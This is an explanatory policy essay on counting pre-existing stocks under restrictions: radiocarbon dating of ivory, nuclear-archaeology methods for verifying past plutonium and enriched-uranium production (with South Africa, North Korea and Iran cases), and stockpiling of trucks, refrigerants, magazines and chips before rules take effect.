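Nuclear weapons tests, mostly in the early 1960s, nearly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the air. The level has been falling since. Plants take in the carbon, elephants eat the plants, and some of the carbon ends up in the elephants' tusks. A tusk grows from the inside, so the ivory lining its hollow base is the newest, and its carbon-14 level shows roughly when the animal died.

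The researchers calibrated the method with 14 elephant hairs collected on known dates between 2001 and 2013. The hairs gave a nearly straight line:

*F* = 11.09197 − 0.0049928 × year

*F* is the carbon-14 level relative to a fixed standard. A reading of 1.06 means that the elephant died in about 2009, and 1.05 means about 2011. A single reading could also match the late 1950s, when the level was rising, so for some tusks the researchers measured an outer layer as well. This older ivory contained more carbon-14, which showed that these tusks had grown while the level was falling.

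Of the 231 tusks dated, about 90% came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure. Only one came from an elephant that had been dead for more than six years, and that one had died about 19 years before. Ivory from long-term stockpiles would have had a wide range of ages, going back to the 1989 ban or earlier, so stockpiles were probably not an important source of the large illegal shipments. East African tusks moved fastest, with 35% seized within a year of the elephant's death, compared with 8% of those from the area around Cameroon, Gabon and Congo.

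These results don't rule out every kind of leak, because government stores also contain recently seized tusks, and a stolen one would look new. The results also don't show whether legal sales help poachers by making it easier to pass off new ivory as old. Investigators would expect to find fresh tusks in shipments bound for a market where dealers reuse the papers of legal carvings.

Radiocarbon dating gives ivory inspectors an advantage over inspectors who had to tell recycled CFCs from new ones, because a laboratory can test an owner's claim about age. But the advantage may be shrinking. If atmospheric carbon-14 had kept falling on the same trend, in 2021 it would have returned to about its level before the nuclear weapons tests, and one reading could no longer separate new ivory from ivory of the 1940s. Comparing layers of a whole tusk would still work, because the carbon-14 level changes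 across a recent tusk but hardly at all across one from before the tests. Small carvings may not have enough layers to compare.

### Antiques, falling prices and the vote of 2025

National bans usually exempt some antiques. Britain, for example, allows sales of registered pieces made before 1947 if they are less than 10% ivory. The 10% limit makes the exemption less useful to smugglers, since they can't hide much new ivory in the inlay of an old box. A general exemption for old carvings would be riskier, because a new figurine made in a traditional style can look much like an old one.

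Prices have fallen since large countries restricted their domestic markets. Daily Maverick (2024) reports United Nations figures showing that wholesale prices in destination markets fell by two-thirds between 2014 and 2018. Raw ivory in Africa sold for about $400 a kilogram between 2014 and 2018 and for less than $200 by 2023. Signs of poaching and trafficking also declined. Cheaper smuggling would have lowered prices but increased poaching, so falling demand is the more likely explanation. The decline began in the mid-2010s and accelerated as controls in the United States and China took effect, so the controls probably contributed but can't fully explain it.

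Countries with large stockpiles still want to sell. Do and colleagues write that countries with stable or growing herds resent the ban, which they feel penalises them for protecting their elephants and deprives them of money for conservation. At the CITES conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025, Namibia proposed selling 46 tons of stockpiled ivory, according to Daily Maverick. Opponents warned that reopening the trade would undo decades of work, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Steynberg and Smit report in *CITES votes no to Namibia's ivory, rhino horn trade proposal* that the proposal lost by 81 votes to 22, with 14 abstentions.

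A country that is refused permission to sell its ivory still has to pay to guard it. According to CITES, governments keep adding tusks from seizures and from elephants that die naturally, so official stocks can grow every year, unlike a closed registry of guns.

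## Whether a past stock can be counted: nuclear material made before inspection

New Zealand's police couldn't work out how many banned rifles were still in private hands, because nobody had registered most of them. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the explosive materials in nuclear weapons, when a country made them before it let inspectors in. But making these materials leaves physical traces that can last for centuries, which gives the inspectors an advantage over the police.

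Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with a particular atomic weight) that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment plants raise this share to 2–4% for most power stations and typically to about 93% for weapons. Reactors produce plutonium when uranium-238, the most common isotope of uranium, absorbs neutrons.

### Material outside inspection

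Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), most countries must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors then apply safeguards, which are checks that nobody has diverted the material to weapons. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep military stocks outside safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

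Inspectors cannot check most of the world's weapons-usable uranium. In *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks*, Podvig, Diakov and colleagues (2017) estimate that the world had about 1,370 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 506 tonnes of plutonium extracted from spent fuel at the end of 2014. Russia and the United States held 93% of the uranium. Only the United States and Britain have published accounts of their military stocks.

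Counting warheads would miss most of the enriched uranium and separated plutonium. *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security* (Göttsche, 2024) cites an estimate that only 15% of the uranium and 7% of the plutonium was in weapons in 2019.

Governments have talked since the 1990s about a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, and disagreement over existing stocks is one of the main obstacles. Some states want the treaty to cover only new production, which would grandfather everything made earlier. They argue that the 1995 negotiating mandate covers only new production, that a broader treaty would attract too little support, and that nobody could verify the old stocks. Most states want past production included. They say the treaty would otherwise do little for disarmament and give countries without nuclear weapons little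 reason to join.

Supporters of a broader treaty have the stronger argument about disarmament. A moderately sophisticated bomb needs as little as 12–15 kg of highly enriched uranium, so the 2014 stock would in principle be enough for about 90,000 bombs without new production. It is harder to say whether anyone could verify the old stocks.

### Checking a first declaration

A state that accepts safeguards declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, site by site. The declaration is correct if the quantities, locations and compositions it lists match what the state holds, and complete if it leaves out no significant amount of material.

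Inspectors check correctness by visiting the sites, counting the containers and measuring their contents. To check completeness, they also have to work out from the country's history how much material it ought to have:

expected stock = material produced or acquired − material used, lost or discarded

The gap between the expected and measured stock is the inventory difference, which the agency calls material unaccounted for. A gap may mean someone has hidden or stolen material, but it often comes from poor measurements or bad bookkeeping.

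Inspectors would reconstruct a plant's production history mainly from its operating records. *Nuclear Archaeology* (Fetter 1993) lists documents they could compare, including records of a reactor's fuel loads, power output and coolant temperatures, and of uranium mining and purchases. A forger would have to make all of these agree, but people who knew the plant well could do it, especially if the records were computer files. For example, they could claim that a reactor had never been refuelled and hide the spent fuel they had removed. They could also disguise weapons-grade uranium production by recording a larger amount of reactor fuel that would have required the same amount of raw uranium and enrichment work.

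The agency's legal powers are also limited. Göttsche points out that states don't have to provide details of their nuclear past. The IAEA does not conclude that all of a country's material is in peaceful use unless the country has also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

### Estimating plutonium from an old reactor

Nuclear archaeology reconstructs past production from physical evidence. Its best-developed method measures the changes neutrons caused in the permanent parts of a reactor. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it releases about 2.4 neutrons. In a reactor built to make plutonium, one of these splits another atom, and uranium-238 absorbs about one more and turns into plutonium-239 over the next few days. The reactor makes about a gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of energy, so one running at 100 megawatts produces roughly 100 grams a day.

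Operators take out the fuel to extract the plutonium, but much of the core stays in place for the reactor's whole life. In many early military reactors, this permanent part was a huge stack of graphite, which slows neutrons. The graphite contains traces of elements such as calcium and nickel, and a few neutrons turn these atoms into radioactive isotopes that hardly exist in nature.

If the new isotope decays very slowly, nearly all of it will still be there decades later. For modest exposures, the share of atoms that have changed is then roughly

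*N*₁ ÷ *N*₀ = σ × Φ

*N*₀ is the original number of atoms and *N*₁ is the number that have changed. σ measures how readily that kind of atom absorbs a neutron, which physicists know from experiments. Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. Inspectors can measure the left side in a sample and calculate Φ from it.

Few isotopes are suitable. Fetter started with 67 that don't occur naturally and have half-lives of more than 100 years. He ruled out gases, which escape, and anything that could have come from the fuel by contamination. Only ten remained that slow neutrons could produce from natural elements. For graphite, calcium-41 and nickel-59 are safer choices than carbon-14, even though graphite is made of carbon, because nitrogen in the graphite also turns into carbon-14. Just eight parts per million of nitrogen would produce as much carbon-14 as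 the graphite itself, and the amount of nitrogen changes over the reactor's life.

Inspectors take samples from several places, since the middle of the core gets more neutrons than the edges. They use a computer model of the reactor to estimate the neutron exposure everywhere else and, from that, how much plutonium the reactor made. Laboratories can measure the isotopes to within a few per cent, but the model and the operating records are less certain, and Fetter expected an overall error of about 10%. *Nuclear Archaeology for Heavy-Water-Moderated Plutonium Production Reactors* (Gasner and Glaser, 2011) reports that later work on graphite reactors put the error at 3–7%.

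Israel, India and Pakistan have relied more on reactors that use heavy water instead of graphite. For these, Gasner and Glaser proposed sampling the aluminium vessel that holds the water. They simulated a Canadian research reactor whose design India copied to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Each fuel channel sampled gives a separate estimate of the reactor's lifetime plutonium output (264 kg in their example), and combining several estimates reduces the error. They had not tried the method on a real reactor.

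A dishonest state could also plausibly understate the plutonium it made in a heavy-water reactor by claiming that it used the spare neutrons to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in weapons. The reactor vessel would look much the same either way, so inspectors could confirm only that the declared amounts of plutonium and tritium together fit the vessel's neutron exposure.

The method also requires that the reactor still be standing. Britain let American scientists take samples from one of its reactors in 1994, and the two countries held a similar exercise in 2022. But no government has reported using nuclear archaeology to prepare a declaration of its stocks.

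### Enrichment plants and waste

Enrichment plants leave behind "tails", uranium with much of its uranium-235 removed. The quantity of tails doesn't show what the plant made. A tonne of tails could be left over from making 5.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 220 kg of reactor fuel.

Fetter suggested measuring a third isotope, uranium-234. It is lighter than uranium-235, so enrichment removes it from the tails faster, and removes more of it when the plant enriches to a higher level. The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails is 10–12% higher after making weapons-grade uranium than after making reactor fuel. However, the uranium-234 content of natural ore can vary by more than 10%. Fetter didn't think this necessarily made the method useless, but inspectors would probably need to know which ore the plant had used.

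Waste from plutonium extraction contains more information, because its mix of isotopes depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor and how many years have passed since. Göttsche proposes analysing this waste together with operating records, reactor samples, direct measurements and computer simulations, so that a forger would have to make all of them agree.

Göttsche tested part of this approach on an imaginary country that admits to one batch of plutonium below weapons grade and hides another of weapons grade. The country made the batches 30 and 10 years ago and mixed their waste. The calculation correctly separated the two and recovered the age of each. Honest records of the declared batch also reduced the error in estimating the hidden one. The example was deliberately simple, though, and a real waste tank may contain material from many batches. Göttsche expected the methods to need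 at least another decade of development.

Even a good estimate of a small country's nuclear material would leave some doubt. Göttsche takes rough figures for North Korea of 35 kg of plutonium, with an error of up to 10%, and 750 kg of highly enriched uranium, with an error of up to 20%. He calculates that the combined uncertainty equals about seven warheads. If North Korea could make a bomb from 12–15 kg of enriched uranium, the uncertainty would equal at least eleven warheads.

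### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa gave up a small nuclear weapons programme before it joined the NPT. In 1992–93 it showed the IAEA thousands of pages of records, and inspectors used them to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the country should have.

The weak point was the tails, because South Africa didn't know exactly how much uranium-235 they contained. It calculated that this left an uncertainty of 526 kg in the uranium-235 in its highly enriched uranium, enough for more than thirty bombs. South Africa said the actual gap between its expected and measured stocks was less than a fifth of that uncertainty. In 1993 the agency accepted that the declaration was consistent with the records, though it couldn't strictly rule out that South Africa had made more.

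The inspectors were relying on South Africa's openness as well as its figures, since even a fifth of 526 kg would be enough for several bombs. They later spent several years measuring the waste more thoroughly and concluded that South Africa had accounted for all its highly enriched uranium.

North Korea's first declaration, in 1992, covered a far smaller amount. The government said it had extracted plutonium only once, in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods that had contained 84 grams of it. It showed inspectors the plutonium, of which 2.4% was the isotope plutonium-240. Plutonium and the waste left over from extracting it should have the same mix of plutonium isotopes. But the plutonium in the waste samples was about 2.25% plutonium-240, so at least some of the waste must have come from extracting other plutonium.

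The agency concluded that North Korea had secretly extracted kilograms more plutonium from the same reactor, a nearby Soviet-supplied one, or both, but it couldn't establish how much.

Physical evidence can disprove a declaration much more easily than it can prove one complete. One mismatched isotope showed that North Korea's account was false, while checking South Africa's took years of measurements and its government's cooperation.

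### Iran: a count lost

Until June 2025 the IAEA had a precise count of Iran's declared enriched uranium. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates the total on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said this material could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Iran says its programme is peaceful.

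The agency could be less sure that the count was complete. Iran had not explained earlier signs of undeclared material, and since February 2021 the agency had had no access to the workshops that made and assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran agreed in September to terms for their return but cancelled the agreement on 20 November. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its 20% and 60% uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

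In June 2026 the agency reported that it could not provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. In September, Britain, France, Germany and the United States noted that the agency still could not verify that Iran had not diverted any of it (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

By late November, inspectors had not verified the highly enriched material for about 17 months, although the IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Bushehr runs on Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%.

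Iran may also have an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe it is in the tunnels.

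Iran says inspections can't resume while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities. It has also asked the UN nuclear agency to keep its information confidential, and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about the programme (Liechtenstein (2026), in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The refusal shows little about what Iran has done with its uranium. A government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason to conceal its uranium, and one that had moved it to build weapons would also refuse access.

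The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judges that Iran's 60% enriched uranium probably survived the strikes of June 2025. If inspectors return and find all the containers, they can measure the contents and compare them with the earlier figures. If some is missing, Iran could say that the bombing destroyed or buried it, which inspectors might find hard to check. The longer inspectors stay away, the more time Iran also has to enrich more uranium without their knowledge.

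### Small errors in large stocks

Safeguards usually aim to detect the loss of even one bomb's worth of material, and Iran's 60% uranium would fit that aim. For plutonium, the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, is 8 kg. A 2% error on a stock of 100 tonnes of plutonium is 2 tonnes, or 250 significant quantities.

| Plutonium stock | Error or gap | Amount in doubt | Significant quantities |
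|---|---|---|---|
| 35 kg, a rough estimate for North Korea | 10% | 3.5 kg | Less than half of one |
| 100 tonnes | 2% | 2 tonnes | 250 |
| 100 tonnes, at the error of the graphite method | 3–7% | 3–7 tonnes | 375–875 |
| 95.4 tonnes, the measured US stock | 2.5%, the reported gap | 2.4 tonnes | 300 |

Inspectors would need to be accurate to 0.008% to bring the uncertainty in a 100-tonne stock below one significant quantity. Combining many estimates would help a little. If a country had made equal amounts in ten reactors and the estimate for each had an independent 5% error, the error in the total would be about 1.6%. But the errors wouldn't be fully independent if inspectors used the same model for every reactor.

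Even with full access to its own sites, the United States found in 2009 that it had 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its records implied. About two-thirds of this inventory difference arose before the late 1960s, when measurements were poorer. It isn't clear that the missing plutonium ever existed, since the early records may have overstated production.

Waste is one of the largest sources of uncertainty in counting past stocks. In 1996 American officials put the plutonium lost to waste at 3.4 tonnes, but later assessments put it at 12.7 tonnes, over a tenth of all the plutonium the country had produced. Part of the increase came from reclassifying 3.7 tonnes that officials already knew about.

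Britain's audited stock of highly enriched uranium was 21.86 tonnes, 0.22 tonnes more than its accounts implied. Officials had destroyed many of the early records, and some of the surviving figures lacked units.

The uncertainty about Russia is much larger and has a different cause. Podvig and colleagues give an error of 125 tonnes either way on the world's highly enriched uranium, mainly because outsiders know so little about Russia's stock of roughly 679 tonnes. At 15 kg each, 125 tonnes is enough for more than 8,000 bombs. Russia could greatly reduce this uncertainty by publishing accounts like the American ones. Further disclosure wouldn't close the American gap, which remains after decades of measurement.

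Inspectors may find it even harder to check how much material a state says it has used up. Large amounts have gone into nuclear tests, submarine fuel and waste, usually without leaving evidence that anyone can measure independently. A state could therefore declare its production honestly and still hide a reserve by exaggerating its losses.

Material that a country has written off may still be recoverable. The Soviet Union left plutonium in the ground at its Semipalatinsk test site, in what is now Kazakhstan. By 2012 the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan had spent 17 years securing it, but around that time a Kazakh survey team found residue in five new areas, some of which held enough for a weapon. As of 2017 nobody had declared the plutonium at the site to the IAEA.

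These errors matter more when fewer weapons remain. Uncertainty about enough material for 300 bombs makes little difference when a country has several thousand. But Göttsche observes that if the United States cut its arsenal to a few hundred, the uncertainty about its material could be about as large as the arsenal. Other governments might then refuse to reduce their own arsenals any further.

### Deferring the check

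Inspectors could accept a lower standard for large stocks. American, Russian and IAEA officials once considered treating 1% of a country's inventory as the significant quantity. For a stock of 100 tonnes of plutonium, that would be one tonne, or 125 times the usual significant quantity. This standard reflects what inspectors can realistically measure, but countries with small stocks would reasonably object to being treated more strictly than countries with large ones.

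In his contribution to Podvig and colleagues, Podvig proposes deferring part of the check instead. A state would divide its nuclear complex into a closed segment and an open one. The closed segment would contain its warheads and other material in active military use. The open segment would contain everything else, including all current and former production plants and any waste.

The state would declare the total amount of material in the closed segment, which it probably knows very accurately, but inspectors wouldn't enter. If the total might reveal how much material each warhead contains, the state could add extra material before declaring the total to disguise that amount. After the declaration, the state could take items out but not add any, as with the American machine-gun registry. Inspectors would measure everything that left.

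Suppose a state declares 30 tonnes of plutonium in the closed segment and removes 28 tonnes over several decades. When it opens the segment, inspectors should find 2 tonnes. They can check this by measuring the plutonium directly, without reconstructing how the state made it, so the 3–7% error of reactor sampling doesn't affect the result.

Meanwhile, inspectors could start work on the open segment. The state would first give an approximate figure. It would then gradually provide more records and access, and correct the figure as measurements improved. Podvig accepts that inspectors might never verify the figure accurately.

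Deferral therefore solves the problem of secrecy better than the problem of completeness. A state that hid 2 tonnes of plutonium before making its declaration could still account for every gram in the closed segment. Inspectors would have to find the hidden material through the open segment, using the same imperfect records and samples as before. They would also need to stop anyone from adding material to places they couldn't enter.

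The proposal would still give inspectors a fixed figure to test, and each verified removal would reduce the amount they had to take on trust. Podvig doesn't claim to have shown that it would work in practice, and he expects persuading governments to make full declarations to be harder than developing ways to verify them.

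## How much is bought before a restriction takes effect

An exempt stock can grow in the months before a restriction takes effect. American manufacturers more than doubled their output of assault weapons in 1994, and others rushed to register machine guns before the 1986 freeze. If the law exempts everything bought before the cut-off date, early buyers get something that later buyers can't have or must pay more for.

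### When buying early pays

Buying early ties up money, takes up space and leaves the owner with an older product. It pays if

*p* × *G* > *F* + *S* + *O*

Here *p* is the chance that the rule takes effect as announced, and *G* is what the buyer gains from having the old version if it does. *F* is the cost of finance, *S* the cost of storage and *O* the value lost to ageing and obsolescence before the buyer needs the item.

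Heavy trucks are an example of a durable good. GAO's *Air Pollution* (2004) reports that trucking companies expected the cleaner engines due in October 2002 to add $1,500 to $6,000 to the price of a $96,000 truck and cut its fuel economy by 2% to 10%. If a new engine adds $4,000 to the price and $1,250 a year to the fuel bill for five years, a truck with the old engine saves its owner $10,250. If owning a truck before the company needs it costs $1,150 a month ($480 in interest, $170 in storage and insurance, and $500 in lost resale value), buying six months early costs $6,900 and leaves a gain of $3,350, but buying a year early loses $3,550. If the rule requiring the new engines has only an even chance of taking effect, the expected saving halves, and it pays to buy only up to about four months early.

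Stockpiling is much more expensive when a product loses value quickly. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 today and the same model will sell for $6,500 in a year. Holding one until then costs $3,500 in lost value, $600 in interest and $100 in storage. The restriction would have to raise the later price by more than $4,200, or about 65%, to justify buying early. For a chip held for two years, the price would have to rise by about 170%.

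These costs mostly disappear if the buyer can use the chips immediately, and stocking up before a complete ban may be worth almost any price. Gun magazines, by contrast, are cheap to store and hardly age, so an owner could reasonably buy a lifetime's supply.

### Purchases brought forward and lasting additions

Some early buyers would have bought the same thing a few months later. Sales after the cut-off help to show how many. Suppose dealers normally sell 1,000 machines a month but sell 1,500 a month in the six months before a rule takes effect, or 3,000 more than usual. If sales then drop to 500 a month for six months before recovering, buyers only changed their timing. If sales go straight back to 1,000 a month, owners have 3,000 more machines than they would otherwise have had.

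Buying earlier can enlarge the exempt stock even if total purchases stay the same. If a new engine rule takes effect between August and November, a company that buys a truck in August instead of November gets the old engine and will keep it for years.

This test works only if a comparable product stays on sale. If a law bans the product completely, legal sales fall to zero however much people bought beforehand, so researchers have to rely on prices or on how long owners' supplies last.

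### Trucks before the 2002 engine standard

In 1998 American regulators found that most of the country's heavy diesel engine makers had sold engines that broke pollution limits. In a settlement, the manufacturers agreed to meet the 2004 standard by October 2002, 15 months early.

GAO analysed monthly production of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category, from January 1992 to June 2003. Manufacturers built about 93,000 of these trucks from April to September 2002, before the deadline. After allowing for economic growth and fuel prices, GAO estimated that 19,000 to 24,000 of them might have been bought early in response to the settlement. Lam and Bausell (2007), using production data for 1992 to 2003, found an increase of 20% to 23% in the same six months. Applied to GAO's total, that would be roughly 15,500 to 17,400 trucks.

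Interviews support the estimate. Four of the ten large trucking companies that GAO contacted said they had each bought between 840 and 5,000 surplus trucks. They were worried about cost, and also about reliability because most manufacturers hadn't supplied test engines early enough. One company reported that idle trucks cost it $16.3 million in revenue in the first quarter of 2003. All five engine makers that GAO interviewed said the rush would have been larger if they had been able to build more engines.

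Production fell sharply after October and recovered during 2003, so buyers had probably made many of their purchases early. These purchases still put more old engines on the road, and GAO concluded that some of the expected fall in pollution would come later than planned.

The drop in production doesn't exactly measure how much buyers changed the timing of their purchases, because they could still get engines that didn't meet the new standard. Caterpillar paid a penalty on each one it sold, and Mercedes didn't have to comply until 2004. The combined market share of the four manufacturers that switched to cleaner engines fell from 73% to 50% between 1998 and September 2003.

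A later study, *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales* (Freeman, Robo and colleagues, 2022), disputes that there was any rush to buy. The study, commissioned by three environmental groups, compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the rules didn't cover. It found that Class 8 sales were 25% below the expected level in the six months before October 2002 and 34% below it in the six months after.

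These figures don't rule out early buying. Truck production had been declining since April 2000, and early orders could have lifted sales during the slump without bringing them back to normal. In GAO's data, production rose from January to September 2002, which fits that explanation.

### The disputed surge of 2006

Estimates for the next engine standard, which applied from the 2007 model year, vary far more. Freeman and colleagues reviewed four, by the consultancy NERA, the economists Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, EPA contractors, and the forecasting firm ACT Research.

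| Study | Extra trucks bought before the rule | Shortfall afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| NERA, 2008 | 119,000 over 24 months | 183,000 over 24 months |
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018 | 32,000 over 7 months | 36,000 over 7 months |
| EPA's contractors, 2021 | None found | About 15,400 over 6 months |
| ACT Research, 2022 (includes some smaller trucks) | 147,000 over 21 months | Assumed equal to the extra purchases |

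The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many trucks companies would have bought without the new standard. NERA assumed sales would have grown 2% a year from 1995, which makes almost no allowance for booms and recessions. The studies also use different starting dates. A truck with a 2006 engine might reach its buyer in 2007, so the same sale can count as before the rule in one study and after it in another.

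Freeman and colleagues' results are ambiguous. Class 8 sales were 49% above the expected level in the second half of 2006 and 11% below it in the next six months, but the later figure wasn't statistically significant. Sales were 45% above the expected level in the full year before January 2007 and 23% below it in the year after, and both results were significant.

They don't accept this as proof of early buying, because most of the fall came in the second half of 2007, not immediately after the deadline. Companies often stop buying trucks shortly before a recession, and one began around the start of 2008. But the delay could also mean manufacturers were still delivering trucks with 2006 engines in early 2007. Some early buying seems likely, but the evidence isn't enough to tell whether it involved 30,000 trucks or several times as many.

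### An uncertain deadline in 2027

American truck buyers face another deadline with the 2027 model year, when a rule adopted in 2023 cuts the limit for nitrogen oxides by more than 80%. Some early estimates put the extra cost above $20,000 a truck, which should have produced a large surge in early purchases. But EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026), published in July, would reduce the cost by up to $6,000 a truck and let manufacturers pay penalties to keep selling engines that miss the standard.

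Trade reports disagree about how much truck buyers rushed to order early. FleetOwner's *Class 8 orders end 2025 on three-year high* reported that analysts attributed a jump in orders in December 2025 partly to the start of a modest rush. By August, Fleet Maintenance's *As EPA27 approaches, fleets still fighting through regulatory fog* reported that the rush had faded because freight companies were short of money and didn't know what the final rule would require. One consultant ordered eight trucks in late June and had them built in about four weeks, which suggests that factories were not overwhelmed. A month later, Fisher (2026), in *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out*, reported that manufacturers had no production slots left for the year.

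Both accounts could be right. The same consultant thought manufacturers hadn't hired enough workers for a surge, and an understaffed factory can sell all its production slots without building many extra trucks.

Companies ordered a record 57,100 Class 8 trucks in November, according to *ACT* (Guthrie, 2026). This is weak evidence of a rush to beat the deadline, because if the 2026 slots were full by September, manufacturers will build most of these trucks in 2027. Some of those will still have current engines, since companies such as Cummins are introducing new ones gradually. *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon* (De Lombaerde, 2026) attributes the increase to strong freight rates and postponed purchases.

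### Refrigerants and magazines

Stockpiling of HFC refrigerants before the European Union's 2015 limits is harder to measure. The Environmental Investigation Agency calls it "huge" but gives no tonnage. Prices peaked only as supplies approached a 37% cut in 2018. The stockpile may have delayed the shortage, but the limits were also looser in the first years, so prices alone can't show how much difference the stockpile made.

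On 29 March 2019, the district judge in *Duncan v. Bonta* blocked California's ban on selling large-capacity gun magazines, and dealers began selling them at once. The judge restored the ban on sales from 5 p.m. on 5 April but protected people who had bought magazines in the meantime.

Gun-rights advocates have claimed that Californians bought more than a million magazines that week. Nobody can check the figure, because the state doesn't register magazines. Few of the buyers can have been making a later legal purchase early, because without the ruling they couldn't have bought the magazines legally at all. Nearly all the magazines therefore added to the state's stock, except those that people would otherwise have bought illegally.

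### Chips and chipmaking tools before export controls

Figures for Chinese stockpiling are often for orders, which can be much larger than deliveries. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American controls. Only about $1 billion was for delivery in 2023. The United States announced tighter controls that October and soon told Nvidia they applied immediately, without the usual 30 days' notice. About four-fifths of the order, by value, was therefore due after the new controls took effect.

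Orders placed before a restriction can greatly overstate the stock that a country has acquired. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 controls, in the first three months of 2025. On 9 April the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export them. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter ending on 27 April show $4.6 billion of H20 sales before the licence requirement and another $2.5 billion that it couldn't ship.

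It's also unclear how many of the orders were a response to the expected controls. Reuters reported in February 2025 that demand for the H20 had jumped after the success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Companies elsewhere that expected no export ban were also buying as many accelerators as they could get.

Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. Chinese customers provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year, though that figure doesn't show how much they stored for later. The United States restricted exports of the memory in December 2024.

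Figures for chipmaking tools are better because ASML reports machines sold as well as orders. China's share of its machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, when new Dutch licensing rules took effect, and reached 49% in the first half of 2024. ASML said it was filling old orders after previously meeting less than half of Chinese demand. The share fell to 27% at the end of 2024 but was back up to 42% by the third quarter of 2025. If Chinese factories had only been buying early, a longer slump would have followed, although fear of further controls could have kept their purchases high.

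### Giving less notice

If a government makes a restriction effective immediately, people have no time to stock up. New Zealand came close to doing this after the Christchurch attack. Even a week's notice can be too long. Traders in Nepal used a week's notice to arrange credit for 14 times the annual limit on CFC imports.

Short notice works less well when the rule requires a new product. Engine makers need time to design a cleaner engine, and trucking companies told GAO that they needed 18 to 24 months to test it. In 2002 the companies had much less time, and they bought more of the old engines because they distrusted the untested ones. For engine standards, supplying test models early might reduce this buying more than shortening the notice would.

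### Setting the cut-off date in the past

Lawmakers can exempt only goods bought before they announced a rule, so that buyers gain nothing by hurrying while lawmakers debate it. *Allocation and Uncertainty* (Nash 2009) cites a proposal by the legal scholar Kyle Logue to apply new tax laws from the day they are introduced in Congress. However, the authorities must be able to tell when each person bought the item, and sellers have a reason to backdate receipts.

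Officials use past dates more often to share out quotas. If they based fishing quotas on current catches, every boat owner would try to catch more fish before the count. The American quotas for halibut and sablefish instead went to people who had owned or leased boats that landed either species between 1988 and 1990. The size of each quota depended on the boat's catch between 1984 and 1990, though the rules didn't take effect until the mid-1990s.

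Boat owners challenged these dates in court and lost. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a later cut-off would have encouraged people to invest in boats the fishery didn't need, just to get a larger quota. Other programmes have also used past years as baselines. The American sulfur dioxide programme based power plants' allowances largely on the fuel they burned from 1985 to 1987, and the Kyoto Protocol measured most countries' greenhouse gas cuts against 1990.

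Companies can still have reason to stockpile a product when quotas are based on past years. The European Union based most HFC quotas on companies' sales from 2009 to 2012, so buying more in 2014 didn't earn a company a larger quota. But gas already on the European market before 2015 didn't count against the quotas, so companies still had a good reason to stockpile it before then.

The method may also become less effective with use, because once companies expect officials to reward past activity, they can increase that activity before anyone announces a rule. Nash suggests varying the years unpredictably, while still using criteria that reward useful behaviour. A company that expects a quota but doesn't know which years will count would have to keep up its extra activity for much longer, at greater cost.

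### Whether past dates are fair

Past dates can seem unfair because people can't adjust to a date they don't know about. Someone who had fished for halibut for twenty years but landed none from 1988 to 1990 got no quota under the American rules. A ban could have worse consequences, because a person who bought something lawfully in April might have to give it up in December.

The best reply to this objection covers only purchases made after the government announced the cut-off date. If it announced in March that later purchases wouldn't be exempt, a buyer in April knew the risk and could have waited. The announcement date is therefore usually much easier to defend than an earlier one. A government that needs an earlier date could refund people who bought between that date and the announcement. The objection is also weaker for quotas, because whichever years officials choose, some people will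 get less than they hoped. But anyone who depended on the activity for a living still has a serious complaint.

### Taxing stocks

A tax on existing stocks makes stockpiling less profitable without making anyone's property illegal. When the American tax on CFCs rose, dealers and manufacturers generally owed the difference on any CFCs they held for sale or further production, so they usually could not avoid a January increase by buying in December.

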